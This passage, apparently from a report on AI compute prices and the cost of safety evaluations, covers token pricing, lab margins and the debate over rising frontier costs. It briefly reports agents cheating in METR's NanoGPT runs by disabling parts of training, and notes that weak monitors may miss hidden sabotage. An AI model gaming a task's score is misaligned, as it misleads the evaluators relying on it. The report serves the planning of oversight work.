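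Expensive memory also reduces how much computing a given investment buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by the big cloud companies will grow by 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% to 68%. If both figures are right, spending on everything other than memory will fall by about 9%. Chip designers can partly adapt. ITHome reports that Nvidia is considering putting a third less memory on a future chip, which would make the same supply of DRAM enough for 50% more chips. The gain for agents would be smaller because they need so much memory.

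A power shortage does more harm by keeping new chips from running than by raising the price of electricity. In the earlier example, power made up about 8% of a chip's rent, so doubling the electricity price would raise the rent by only about 8%. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) says that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and that power infrastructure takes years. A shortage could therefore outlast a two-year budget, as the polysilicon shortage did for buyers of solar modules.

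Published prices often lag behind a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that rental firms keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods and let the chips sell out. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none left. Labs can also ration use without raising prices, by capping how many tokens each customer may use per minute. A planner should therefore record how long it takes to get chips or a higher usage limit, as well as what they cost.

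### When cheaper AI raises demand

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1%. If it is above 1, a lower price raises total spending. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites July data from Vercel, which sells tools for building websites. The average price per token fell by 13.6% while token use rose by 59%, so spending rose by 37%. If the lower price had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 3. The true figure is probably lower, since better models and new customers also increase use.

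Soon after the release of DeepSeek's R1, Epoch AI argued in an essay that the effect of greater efficiency on AI spending depends on how easily AI can replace other things companies pay for, especially labour. If it replaces them easily, companies respond to a lower price by shifting more of their spending to AI. More efficient training also makes larger training runs more worthwhile. Many commentators thought R1's efficiency would reduce spending on chips, but the record so far supports Epoch AI's argument. The computing needed to train a model of given quality fell about threefold a year, while spending on AI computing grew more than a thousandfold.

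The essay also describes how such growth can end. Computers rose from almost nothing to about 1% of American output between 1959 and 2000 as computing became vastly cheaper. Their share then declined because most people who wanted a computer had one, and further price cuts no longer brought in enough new buyers. Similarly, if everyone already has an adequate chatbot, halving the computing it needs mainly reduces total computing. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this decline if it can automate a large share of human work.

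More spending does not have to mean higher prices. Suppose that buyers want *D × p^(−η)* tokens at price *p*, where *η* is the elasticity and *D* is the number of tokens they would buy at today's price, set to 1. Suppose also that there are *C* chips and each produces *g* tokens. The price settles where buyers want exactly as many tokens as the chips can produce:

*p = (D / (C × g))^(1/η)*

An efficiency gain raises *g* and so lowers the price per token, even if total spending goes up. It can also raise the rent on a chip, because each chip now produces more, so chip rents can rise while token prices fall. With an elasticity of 1.5, a threefold efficiency gain cuts the token price by about half and raises the rent by 44%, if nothing else changes.

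Token prices rise only when *D* grows faster than *C × g*, as it might if companies found many new uses for agents. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year, the rate Li measured for arithmetic capacity, and efficiency triples, supply grows 7.8-fold. The price then falls by 26% if *D* grows fivefold, but rises by a third if *D* grows twelvefold.

Inelastic demand makes these swings larger. With an elasticity of 0.5, the twelvefold growth in demand would raise the price 2.4-fold. Xing expects demand to become less elastic as companies build AI into their products, and predicts intermittent price rises by 2027 and large swings after that. Those dates are guesses, but demand may already be fairly inelastic. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return 5 to 10 times their cost, so prices would have to rise a long way before customers cut back.

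The formula leaves out the labs' own considerable use of chips. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use, which compete with customers for the same chips.

While demand grows faster than supply, prices fall more slowly or rise. They can return to their old trend once new data centres open, and may fall below it if demand is weaker than expected. A lab's revenue per dollar of computing gives some warning of these changes. Anthropic's rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and a sustained fall would suggest that capacity is catching up. Better efficiency also raises the ratio, so a planner should check chip rents too.

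### Are today's prices subsidised?

If a provider charges half of what a token costs to serve and then ends that subsidy, the price doubles once. When prices are falling tenfold a year, that sets a buyer back about four months. A workload that costs $100,000 today would cost $20,000 after one year instead of $10,000, and the price would then keep falling as fast as before.

Extrapolation can also overstate future price falls if a subsidy grew during the period analysts measured. Suppose prices fell tenfold a year for two years while the subsidy rose from nothing to 50%. Costs then fell only about sevenfold a year, and the growing subsidy accounted for the rest of the price drop. Once the subsidy stops growing, prices can fall only sevenfold a year, even if the provider never withdraws it.

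Xing states that providers price tokens far below the cost of serving them to win customers, and compares the market to the early years of deregulated electricity, but the passage gives no provider's costs. Others point to the labs' losses. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes as reported rather than filed. But those costs include research and the training of new models, so a company can make a large loss overall and still profit on every token it sells.

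The best evidence on margins comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned sale of shares. Tom's Hardware calculates from it that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, leaving 85% of revenue. Partner fees and marketing reduce that to 66%. A year earlier these margins were 12% and 2%, so the claim that prices are subsidized was much more plausible in early 2025 than it is now.

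The 85% margin leaves out some costs that customers will have to cover if the business is to last. Free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, and including it lowers the margin to about 81%. Research is a larger cost, and Anthropic has to keep developing new models to maintain its income. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* says that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Counting half of research spending as a cost of sales, a share OnlyCFO chose arbitrarily, lowers the margin to 55.5%. Even so, customers may already be paying enough to cover the full cost. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

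Anthropic's average price is therefore nearly seven times what it spends on serving customers, so there is more room for competition to lower the price than for the end of a subsidy to raise it. Anthropic may still lose money on particular products, such as subscriptions with heavy users. The filing doesn't cover other providers' margins, and Anthropic warns that its own may narrow as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

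A planner can look for prices that a provider labels as temporary, such as OpenAI's promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. They can also compare a lab's price with what several independent hosts charge for an open model of similar ability. Small hosts can't sell at a loss for long, so a lab's price far below theirs may not last.

### Fewer sellers, retired models and larger bills

If competitors leave the market, the remaining sellers can charge more. In the standard economic model, a single seller earns the most by charging *η / (η − 1)* times its cost, where *η* is the elasticity of demand. That is 1.5 times the cost when the elasticity is 3 and twice the cost when it is 2. Once the seller reaches that price, the price falls in proportion to cost, so the loss of competition raises the price level without changing how fast it falls afterward. If competition disappears gradually, prices fall more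 slowly during the transition. For example, if margins widen until the price has doubled relative to cost over two years, an annual decline factor of 4.5 becomes 3.2 during those years.

Competition among hosts of open models limits how far prices can rise, but markets further up the supply chain lack that protection. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together take about 87% of DRAM revenue, according to udn. A safety team can get useful warning of price rises by tracking how many companies host the model it relies on and how much the second-cheapest charges.

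When a provider retires a model, its customers have to move to the next cheapest one that does the job. If a grader costs a team $10,000 a year and the next adequate model costs $25,000, retirement raises the bill 2.5-fold, and the team also has to test the replacement. Labs that earn most of their revenue from models under six months old have little commercial reason to keep older ones running. A team can keep running an open model itself after every host has dropped it, but one H100 running all year at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000, however few transcripts it grades. Teams can prepare by noting announced retirement dates and keeping a tested replacement ready.

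A bill can also rise while the list price stays the same. If a new model's tokeniser splits the same text into 30% more tokens, as in Anthropic's newer models, and its answers also contain 50% more text, the output from each task costs almost twice as much. A new tokeniser raises costs only once, but answers that grow longer every year slow the decline in costs, as they do in Korinek and McKelvey's estimate. But Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, because of a lower price and better efficiency. Recording the cost of each finished task shows changes in either direction.

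How a team pays can matter more than the price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, while individuals can buy fixed monthly subscriptions. Suppose a researcher on a $200 monthly plan uses tokens worth $2,000 at list price. If the provider replaces the plan with metered billing, the same usage would immediately cost ten times as much. Free tokens, such as those METR receives from the labs, carry the same risk. Each team should know what its current use would cost at list price, even if it pays much less.

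### Models with no market price

A lab may shelve a model, suspend it after an incident, or offer its strongest capabilities only to vetted customers. Anthropic includes such trusted access programmes among its defences against misuse in its IPO filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In late October, thezvi noted that two new models, Wonder and Argon, were still being evaluated.

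The cost of a capability can't start falling for ordinary buyers until someone sells it. If a lab delays a model's release by six months and no rival offers an equivalent, the price curve for that capability starts six months late. If the lab never releases the model widely, there is no price to extrapolate. Published trends don't show these gaps, because they include only models that people can buy.

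Restrictions are a problem for red-teaming. A team that wants to test defences against hacking may need an automated attacker with the skills that a lab withholds from the public, and the public version may refuse most of the team's requests. If it refuses 80% of attempts at random and each attempt costs the same, a usable attempt costs five times as much on average. If it always refuses the same kind of request, repeating the request doesn't help. The team then has to apply for trusted access, use a weaker open model, or pay human experts.

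An outside evaluator can test a restricted model only if the lab grants access, so its budget should give the test a date and a condition, such as a signed access agreement, instead of a price extrapolated from a trend. The terms of access also affect the cost. For example, a lab may supply free tokens but require the evaluator to work on the lab's premises, so the evaluator pays for salaries and travel instead of tokens.

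## The rising cost of using the newest models

To test a newly released model, an evaluator has to run that model, often on the hardest tasks it can manage. The argument for shrinking budgets therefore fails for these tests, because its third premise is that models of fixed performance are good enough for safety work. That premise does hold for many graders.

### How the frontier cost can rise while other costs fall

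The frontier cost can rise even if every task gets cheaper, because the hardest task a model can do keeps changing. The example below is hypothetical and sorts tasks by how long they take a person.

| Task | Lowest cost this year | Lowest cost next year |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of human work | $10 | $2 |
| Five hours of human work | no model can do it | $100 |

Both costs fall when capability is held fixed. METR (2026) notes that the spending needed to reach a score is finite only if the model can reach that score, so the cost of the five-hour task falls from infinity, when no model can do it, to $100. But an evaluator who tests each year's best model on the hardest task it can do pays $10 this year and $100 next year.

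The frontier cost of a run is the length of the task multiplied by the cost per hour of human work. In the example, the task becomes five times as long and the hourly cost doubles from $10 to $20, so a run costs ten times as much. The decline factor *r* is not used here because it describes how a task's price falls after a model first manages the task. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models has actually risen 3- to 18-fold a year.

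### Ord's case for a lasting burden

Labs build reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards correct answers. In October 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. In an early example, RL improved a model somewhat at a given output length, but letting it reason for about 30 times as long improved it more.

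Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, compared the two effects using charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. On the AIME mathematics competition, using 100 times more computing during use raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL training. A later chart for o3 shows a roughly similar result, with 10,000 times more RL training raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

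So far, labs have been able to afford such increases because they started with very little RL. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text. Once RL uses as much computing as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mostly from longer outputs. A lab can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but longer outputs raise the cost of every use.

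Two months later, Ord looked for this effect in agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a METR chart showing the longest tasks each model could complete with a 50% success rate at each level of spending. He divided the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the task to get an hourly cost. The last column below multiplies the hourly cost by that time to give the cost of an attempt.

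| | Length of task | Hourly cost | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human software engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

The agents fail at half of these tasks. They cost much less per hour on the tasks that suit them best, from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Models that could do longer tasks tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest and near the limit of their ability. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend in task length partly reflects unsustainable spending.

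The evidence is thin because the chart covers only a few models, and Ord did not fit a trend or plot hourly cost against release date. He also suspects that the OpenAI costs, which METR estimated from o1's, are several times too high. That would weaken the comparison with human wages but wouldn't change the shape of GPT-5's curve, on which a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. In February 2026, Ord described the METR data as only weak evidence of a noisy trend (Tremlett and Ord, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, 2026).

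### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied to Ord that month. It accepted that harder tasks often need longer outputs and that using a new capability can be expensive at first, but it mainly objected that the expense is temporary. If the first AI able to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to use, a tenfold annual decline would cut that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

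In the reply's main measured example, the FrontierMath comparison, the cost fell more slowly than that, about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the $50,000 task would still cost about $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI accepted that the weaknesses of small, distilled models could slow the decline.

Epoch AI also questioned the comparison between RL and longer outputs. OpenAI's charts contain few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In a study at a much smaller scale, one RL method improved more than twice as fast as another with added computing. OpenAI may have had little reason to make its early RL efficient, because RL was a small part of the training cost.

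Ord and Epoch AI agree that a new capability gets cheaper with time. Ord writes in his essay on agents that users may have to wait until costs come down, and Epoch AI thinks the wait will be short. A short wait may be only a minor inconvenience for a company deciding whether to automate a task, but an evaluator whose results are supposed to inform a release decision can't wait, and there will be a newer model to test by the time the price has fallen.

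### Longer tasks or less affordable ones

An agent's cost per task can rise because it does bigger tasks or because it costs more relative to a person doing the same task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a reply to Ord on the Alignment Forum, argues that only the second kind of increase makes AI less affordable. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $6 when an engineer would charge $120. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $48, the cost has risen eightfold but is still 5% of the engineer's fee. If the successor costs $480 for the same eight-hour task, that is 50% of the engineer's fee, and agents can't improve much further by raising that percentage before a person becomes cheaper.

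The post proposes plotting the length of task each model can do against the model's cost as a share of the cost of having a human do it. It predicts that a model's cost will grow in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the model nears its limits. For some easily checked work, doubling the task length might take eight times the computing. In Ord's figures for GPT-5, the cost rises even faster, growing nearly tenfold with each doubling of task length between 45 minutes and two hours.

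The post suggests that progress in 2025 probably came mostly from models that could do longer tasks before reaching this steep stretch. If so, the rising cost of agents on METR's tasks need not mean that AI is becoming less affordable. But the post's curves use invented data, so they show what to measure but don't settle the dispute. A commenter also objected that agents may try many wrong approaches on loosely specified work, which would shorten the proportional stretch outside benchmarks.

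METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) provides data from a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that speeding up the training by 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then had several models work alone on the March 2026 record. For each model, METR looked for the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more than a human for the same money.

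GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their budget was zero. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, and the highest budget was $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The newer models therefore remained good value at higher spending, as we would expect from the Alignment Forum post. However, this result comes from a single problem whose human cost is very uncertain, and The Decoder notes that METR didn't test the models released since, such as Claude Opus 5.

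Experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most of these runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, but if experiments account for 80% of the cost of a $10,000 run, the run would still cost $8,000 if the tokens were free.

Better data could settle much of the dispute. For each new model, researchers would need to know the minimum spending required for it to complete tasks of a given length, and what a person would charge for the same tasks. If the AI's cost as a percentage of the human cost keeps rising with newer models, Ord is right about affordability. Repeating the measurement a year later with the cheapest model that can do the same tasks would test Epoch AI's claim that the cost burden shrinks over time.

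METR couldn't just give Ord its total spending, because METR often runs agents well past the point where they stop improving. AISI researchers have collected data closer to what is needed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its final score. Converting those counts to dollars and adding human costs would give the curves that both sides need.

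A safety team may need a larger budget whichever side is right. If the longest feasible tasks triple in length and the hourly cost stays the same, a run of the longest task costs three times as much. Comparing that cost with an engineer's wages doesn't help a team that never planned to hire one for the task.

The growth may not last, because labs and customers have to pay for it. Ord predicted in the February discussion that progress would slow appreciably from 2027, partly because longer outputs cost more. A planner should therefore be as wary of projecting a rise in frontier costs for many years as of projecting the fall in fixed-capability costs.

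### Which models a team can replace

A team can't swap a subject model for a cheaper one, so the third premise holds only for supporting models, and only while the job stays just as difficult.

In an earlier example, a team spent $60,000 a year on one subject model and $40,000 on graders, and its total annual cost fell to about $52,000 after two years. Suppose the team instead switches to the newest model each year and gives it the hardest tasks it can do. If the cost of those runs triples annually, the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, the subject model will cost $540,000 a year after two years. Even if the cost of grading falls 13-fold a year, the team will save less than $40,000 a year on grading.

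Many safety tests are less exposed to rising costs than tests of long tasks are. A test of whether a model reveals dangerous instructions may need only short answers, so its cost depends mainly on the new model's list price and how much the model reasons. In the February discussion, Ord said that METR's work on ever longer tasks was potentially more exposed to rising costs than tests more directly related to safety. He still expected the amount of computing that evaluators can put to good use to grow faster than their staff sustainably can.

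### An old test on a new model

Running last year's test on a new model can take more or fewer tokens than it did on the old one. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same tasks to successive OpenAI and Anthropic models. Newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks. Token use showed no clear change on the other two, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions).

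A stronger model also fails less often, which saves money if failed runs continue until they reach the token limit. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens each, and a successful run takes 2 million. A model that solves 50 tasks uses 600 million tokens, while one that solves 80 uses 360 million. Rerunning the test with the stronger model costs 40% less if its token price is the same, and 20% more if its price is twice as high.

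However, testing the new model at the old limit may understate what it can do. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, and the later models generally kept improving for longer than the two oldest. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. But on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points.

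Suppose the team in the example raises the limit to 100 million tokens and the new model solves ten more tasks, using 50 million tokens on each. The test then uses 1.66 billion tokens, more than four times as many as before. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets, so the team may also have to rerun the older model at the higher limit. The general fall in AI costs would do little to make that rerun cheaper, because the price of an existing model rarely changes much.

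### Checking work by a stronger model

A grader can be much weaker than the model it grades if someone has already written down what a good answer contains. AISI used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to grade answers from models as recent as GPT-5.4. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the grader could follow scoring guides written by physicians. A team can expect the cost of this kind of grading to fall, since the job stays much the same when the answers come from a newer model.

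Grading is harder when there is no answer key. In METR's NanoGPT runs, the score was the training time, but The Decoder reports that the agents sometimes cheated, for example by turning off parts of the training just before the finish. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 70% of the better models' contributions were good enough to include. A cheap model that read only the scores would have missed these problems. As subject models take on more advanced work, a team may need stronger graders or more human experts, and neither gets cheaper just because an old capability does.

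A monitor can also be weaker than the model it checks, since detecting an agent copying a password file takes less skill than breaking into the server. Better access may make up for some lack of ability, as METR's exercise at Anthropic suggested. But a weak monitor may miss sabotage hidden in code it can't interpret.

The budget depends on whether the monitor has to improve along with the subject model. Suppose that a monitor can safely be *L* years behind the frontier but no further. If *F(t)* is the frontier cost in year *t*, and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year once a capability exists, the monitor costs

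*F(t − L) / r^L*

With a one-year lag, a frontier cost that triples annually and an *r* of 10, the monitor costs one-thirtieth as much as a frontier model, but its cost still triples every year. If it costs $3,300 now, it will cost about $30,000 in two years. A budget that assumed a fixed capability would allow only $33 by then.

A team can find out which case applies by testing its current grader or monitor on transcripts from each new subject model, including some with known problems. If the old grader or monitor still catches those problems, the team can budget for a falling price. If the team has to upgrade with every release, it should budget for the price of the newest models.

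## What it costs to evaluate a model

An evaluator who tests a new model pays for more than the tokens it uses. The cost of one evaluation is

*C = N × k × (T × p + g + i) + H + S*

where *N* is the number of tasks, *k* the number of runs per task, *T* the tokens per run and *p* the average price per token. Each run also costs *g* to grade and *i* for infrastructure. *H* is the cost of human baselines, in which people attempt the same tasks for comparison, and *S* is the cost of staff.

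The number of tasks in a typical evaluation has fallen. The MMLU exam has about 14,000 questions, while nine widely used agent benchmarks have between 33 and 307 tasks each (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Evaluation Reliability*). But tokens per run have risen by a much larger factor. If an exam answer takes 300 tokens, the whole exam takes about 4 million, but 100 agent tasks at 10 million tokens each take a billion. Evaluators also run each task more times than they used to, because agents' results vary from run to run.

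The price per token of the newest models shows no clear trend. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at $10 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at $75. At current list prices, GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much as GPT-5 did, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs about half as much as Opus 4.1 did. Grading gets cheaper when a small model can do it. Wages, which make up most of *H* and *S*, do not fall with AI prices.

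### Costs that evaluators have published

The EvalEval Coalition, a group that promotes shared evaluation data, collected many evaluation costs in its April 2026 article on Hugging Face. Its best-known figure comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-based project that tests agents under standard conditions. Kapoor and colleagues confirm that 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 per run.

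HAL's design allowed only one run per task for each combination of model and scaffold. Hugging Face projects that eight runs per task would cost about $320,000. The repeats would help measure reliability. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, success can drop from 60% in single runs to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times out of eight. If failures were independent, the second figure would be under 2%. The agent must therefore be reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, and one run per task isn't enough to tell them apart.

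*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) checked HAL's costs separately and found a total of about $46,000 for 242 benchmark passes, or an average of $190 each. The $2,829 GAIA pass mentioned earlier was the most expensive, before any discount for cached text, but the median GAIA pass cost $140. Higher spending did not reliably lead to a better score. Hugging Face lists a GAIA pass by OpenAI's o3 that cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while a different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686.

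Hugging Face puts the total cost of PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate research papers, at about $9,500. The parts add up to a similar figure, $9,680: $8,000 to run the o1 model on 20 papers, $1,320 to grade the results with the small o3-mini, and $360 for 12 hours of GPU time per paper. A version that skips running the code costs about $4,200 but doesn't test whether the replication works.

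The scaffold can affect the cost as much as the model does, as the 33-fold spread in Exgentic's costs showed. In HAL's tests on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points.

These figures are mostly out of date. All the HAL paper's models date from 2025 or earlier, OpenAI had already cut o3's price by 80%, and HAL has since paused testing new models to work on reliability. Newer tests have much higher spending limits. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had resolved by August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, so a full pass could cost up to $20,400 per model. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models, including Claude Fable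 5.1, resolved none.

The Astra pass cost more than planned. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the evaluators metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. About 65 attempts reached it, so the pass must have cost around $37,000, although the paper puts the benchmark run at roughly $20,000. The evaluators then discarded one success because it had cost $405 at the true prices.

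With further attempts on larger budgets, Astra resolved five conjectures in all. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 under the $300 limit. The cost varied widely even on one problem. Astra disproved the same conjecture in all six attempts, at between $47 and $271 each. With a $100 limit, only two of those attempts would have succeeded.

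Grading was cheap because the models had to write formal proofs that software can check. First Proof, another test of research mathematics, accepts proofs in ordinary language. Its second round needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three on each, and the organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

### How the token limit changes the score

In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking. McFadyen and colleagues then extended the work to other fields. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. The table compares the limits evaluators usually publish with the study's higher limits for the five benchmarks outside hacking.

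| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

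The gains differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, gives a much larger gain of about 25% for the two software benchmarks, but it measures from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from the limits already in common use. An evaluator who allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro can therefore save money by not raising the limit.

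Low token limits hid more of the models' ability on hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short exercises were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit can affect whether a model appears to cross a safety threshold. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the strongest models, this length was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a policy required extra safeguards at 8 hours, these models would need them only if they were tested at the higher limit. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

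Low token limits affect long tasks most because those tasks need the most tokens. AISI fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. But AISI also gives rough examples that imply a much steeper rise, with millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week. Any estimate for week-long tasks is therefore very uncertain. At an average of $2 per million tokens, a run of a billion tokens costs $2,000, and five runs on each of 20 such tasks cost $200,000.

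Extra spending can also be wasted. In HAL's tests, asking a model to reason more gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but that the highest spending did not necessarily give the best score on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work.

Scores also depend on how an evaluator divides the tokens between runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a question as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score was 42% with one long run and 61% with ten shorter ones. On FrontierMath, the scores were 63% and 65%. Feedback also increased the gain from a higher limit on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 15.5 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3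 points when they didn't.

Evaluators therefore need to report each score with the token limit, the number of attempts and the feedback the model received. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against tokens. Runs at the high end of that curve are expensive, so evaluators often have to use fewer tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) allowed 100 million tokens per run and five runs per problem, and used only fourteen problems to fit its computing budget. Each agent could still use up to 7 billion tokens, counting cached text.

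### Human baselines and staff

Hugging Face gives no price for the 71 expert attempts behind METR's RE-Bench, but a rough estimate is possible. RE-Bench allows eight hours per attempt, so the experts may have worked up to 568 hours. At $120 an hour, the rate for a software engineer in Ord's comparison, their time would cost about $68,000. The GPUs for all 71 attempts would add $1,400 to $8,500.

An evaluator can reuse a baseline for every later model, so the cost per model falls as long as the tasks remain useful. But a task stops being useful once models almost always succeed at it. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its hacking suite, which take a person up to 12 hours, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Measuring stronger models requires longer tasks, and a baseline for a 40-hour task costs five times as much in wages as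 one for an 8-hour task. Evaluators can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take, but this makes the comparison with people less accurate.

Open problems need no human baseline, but they also become less useful as tests once they are solved. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and later models may have seen those solutions in training. Dropping all 17 would leave 51 conjectures and cut the maximum cost of a pass to $15,300. It would also remove every success so far, so any comparison with older models would start from a score of zero.

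Staff time can cost more than running the model. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, according to Kapoor and colleagues. At $120 an hour, that is $4,800, about 30 times the median price of a pass through HAL's small version of SWE-bench Verified. HAL's shared software cut setup to hours but needs maintenance. When OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models, several scaffolds stopped working. Some providers also replaced a model with a different version under the same name without telling customers.

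Mistakes in an evaluation can waste the money spent on it. HAL paid for tests with one τ-bench scaffold, then used a model to search the logs and found that the scaffold contained examples from the benchmark itself. HAL had to discard the results.

### What evaluators can save

Evaluators can save the most on static tests, in which a model answers each question once. HELM, a large set of such tests, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Hugging Face reports that later researchers reproduced nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another project estimated MMLU scores to within about 2% using 100 well-chosen questions. This works because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the differences between models. The shorter tests are less precise, so they may rank two models with similar scores in the wrong order.

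Agent benchmarks shrink much less. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. The information a task gives about agents' ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that pass it. This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% and only 0.05 at 5%. The filter removes 44% to 70% of tasks, shrinking the benchmark by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, which Hugging Face rounds to between 2 and 3.5.

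Part of the reason is that these benchmarks already have few tasks, and the tasks have little in common. On Online Mind2Web, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was only 0.03, so one task can't stand in for many others. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only four of the 65 tasks had pass rates in the middle range, too few for the method to work.

The shortened tests rank agents well but estimate their scores badly. When Ndzomga applied the best selection methods to scaffolds that hadn't been used to choose the tasks, they still ranked 90% of pairs of agents correctly. But they explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% for familiar scaffolds. This is a serious problem because safety evaluators often need to know whether a model has passed a fixed threshold. The filter also removes tasks that almost every earlier agent failed, and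 success on those may be the earliest sign of a dangerous new ability.

Sometimes an evaluator can gain more by spreading runs differently than by cutting them. Hardy and colleagues calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models as

*reliability = M / (M + A/n + B/m + E/(n × m))*

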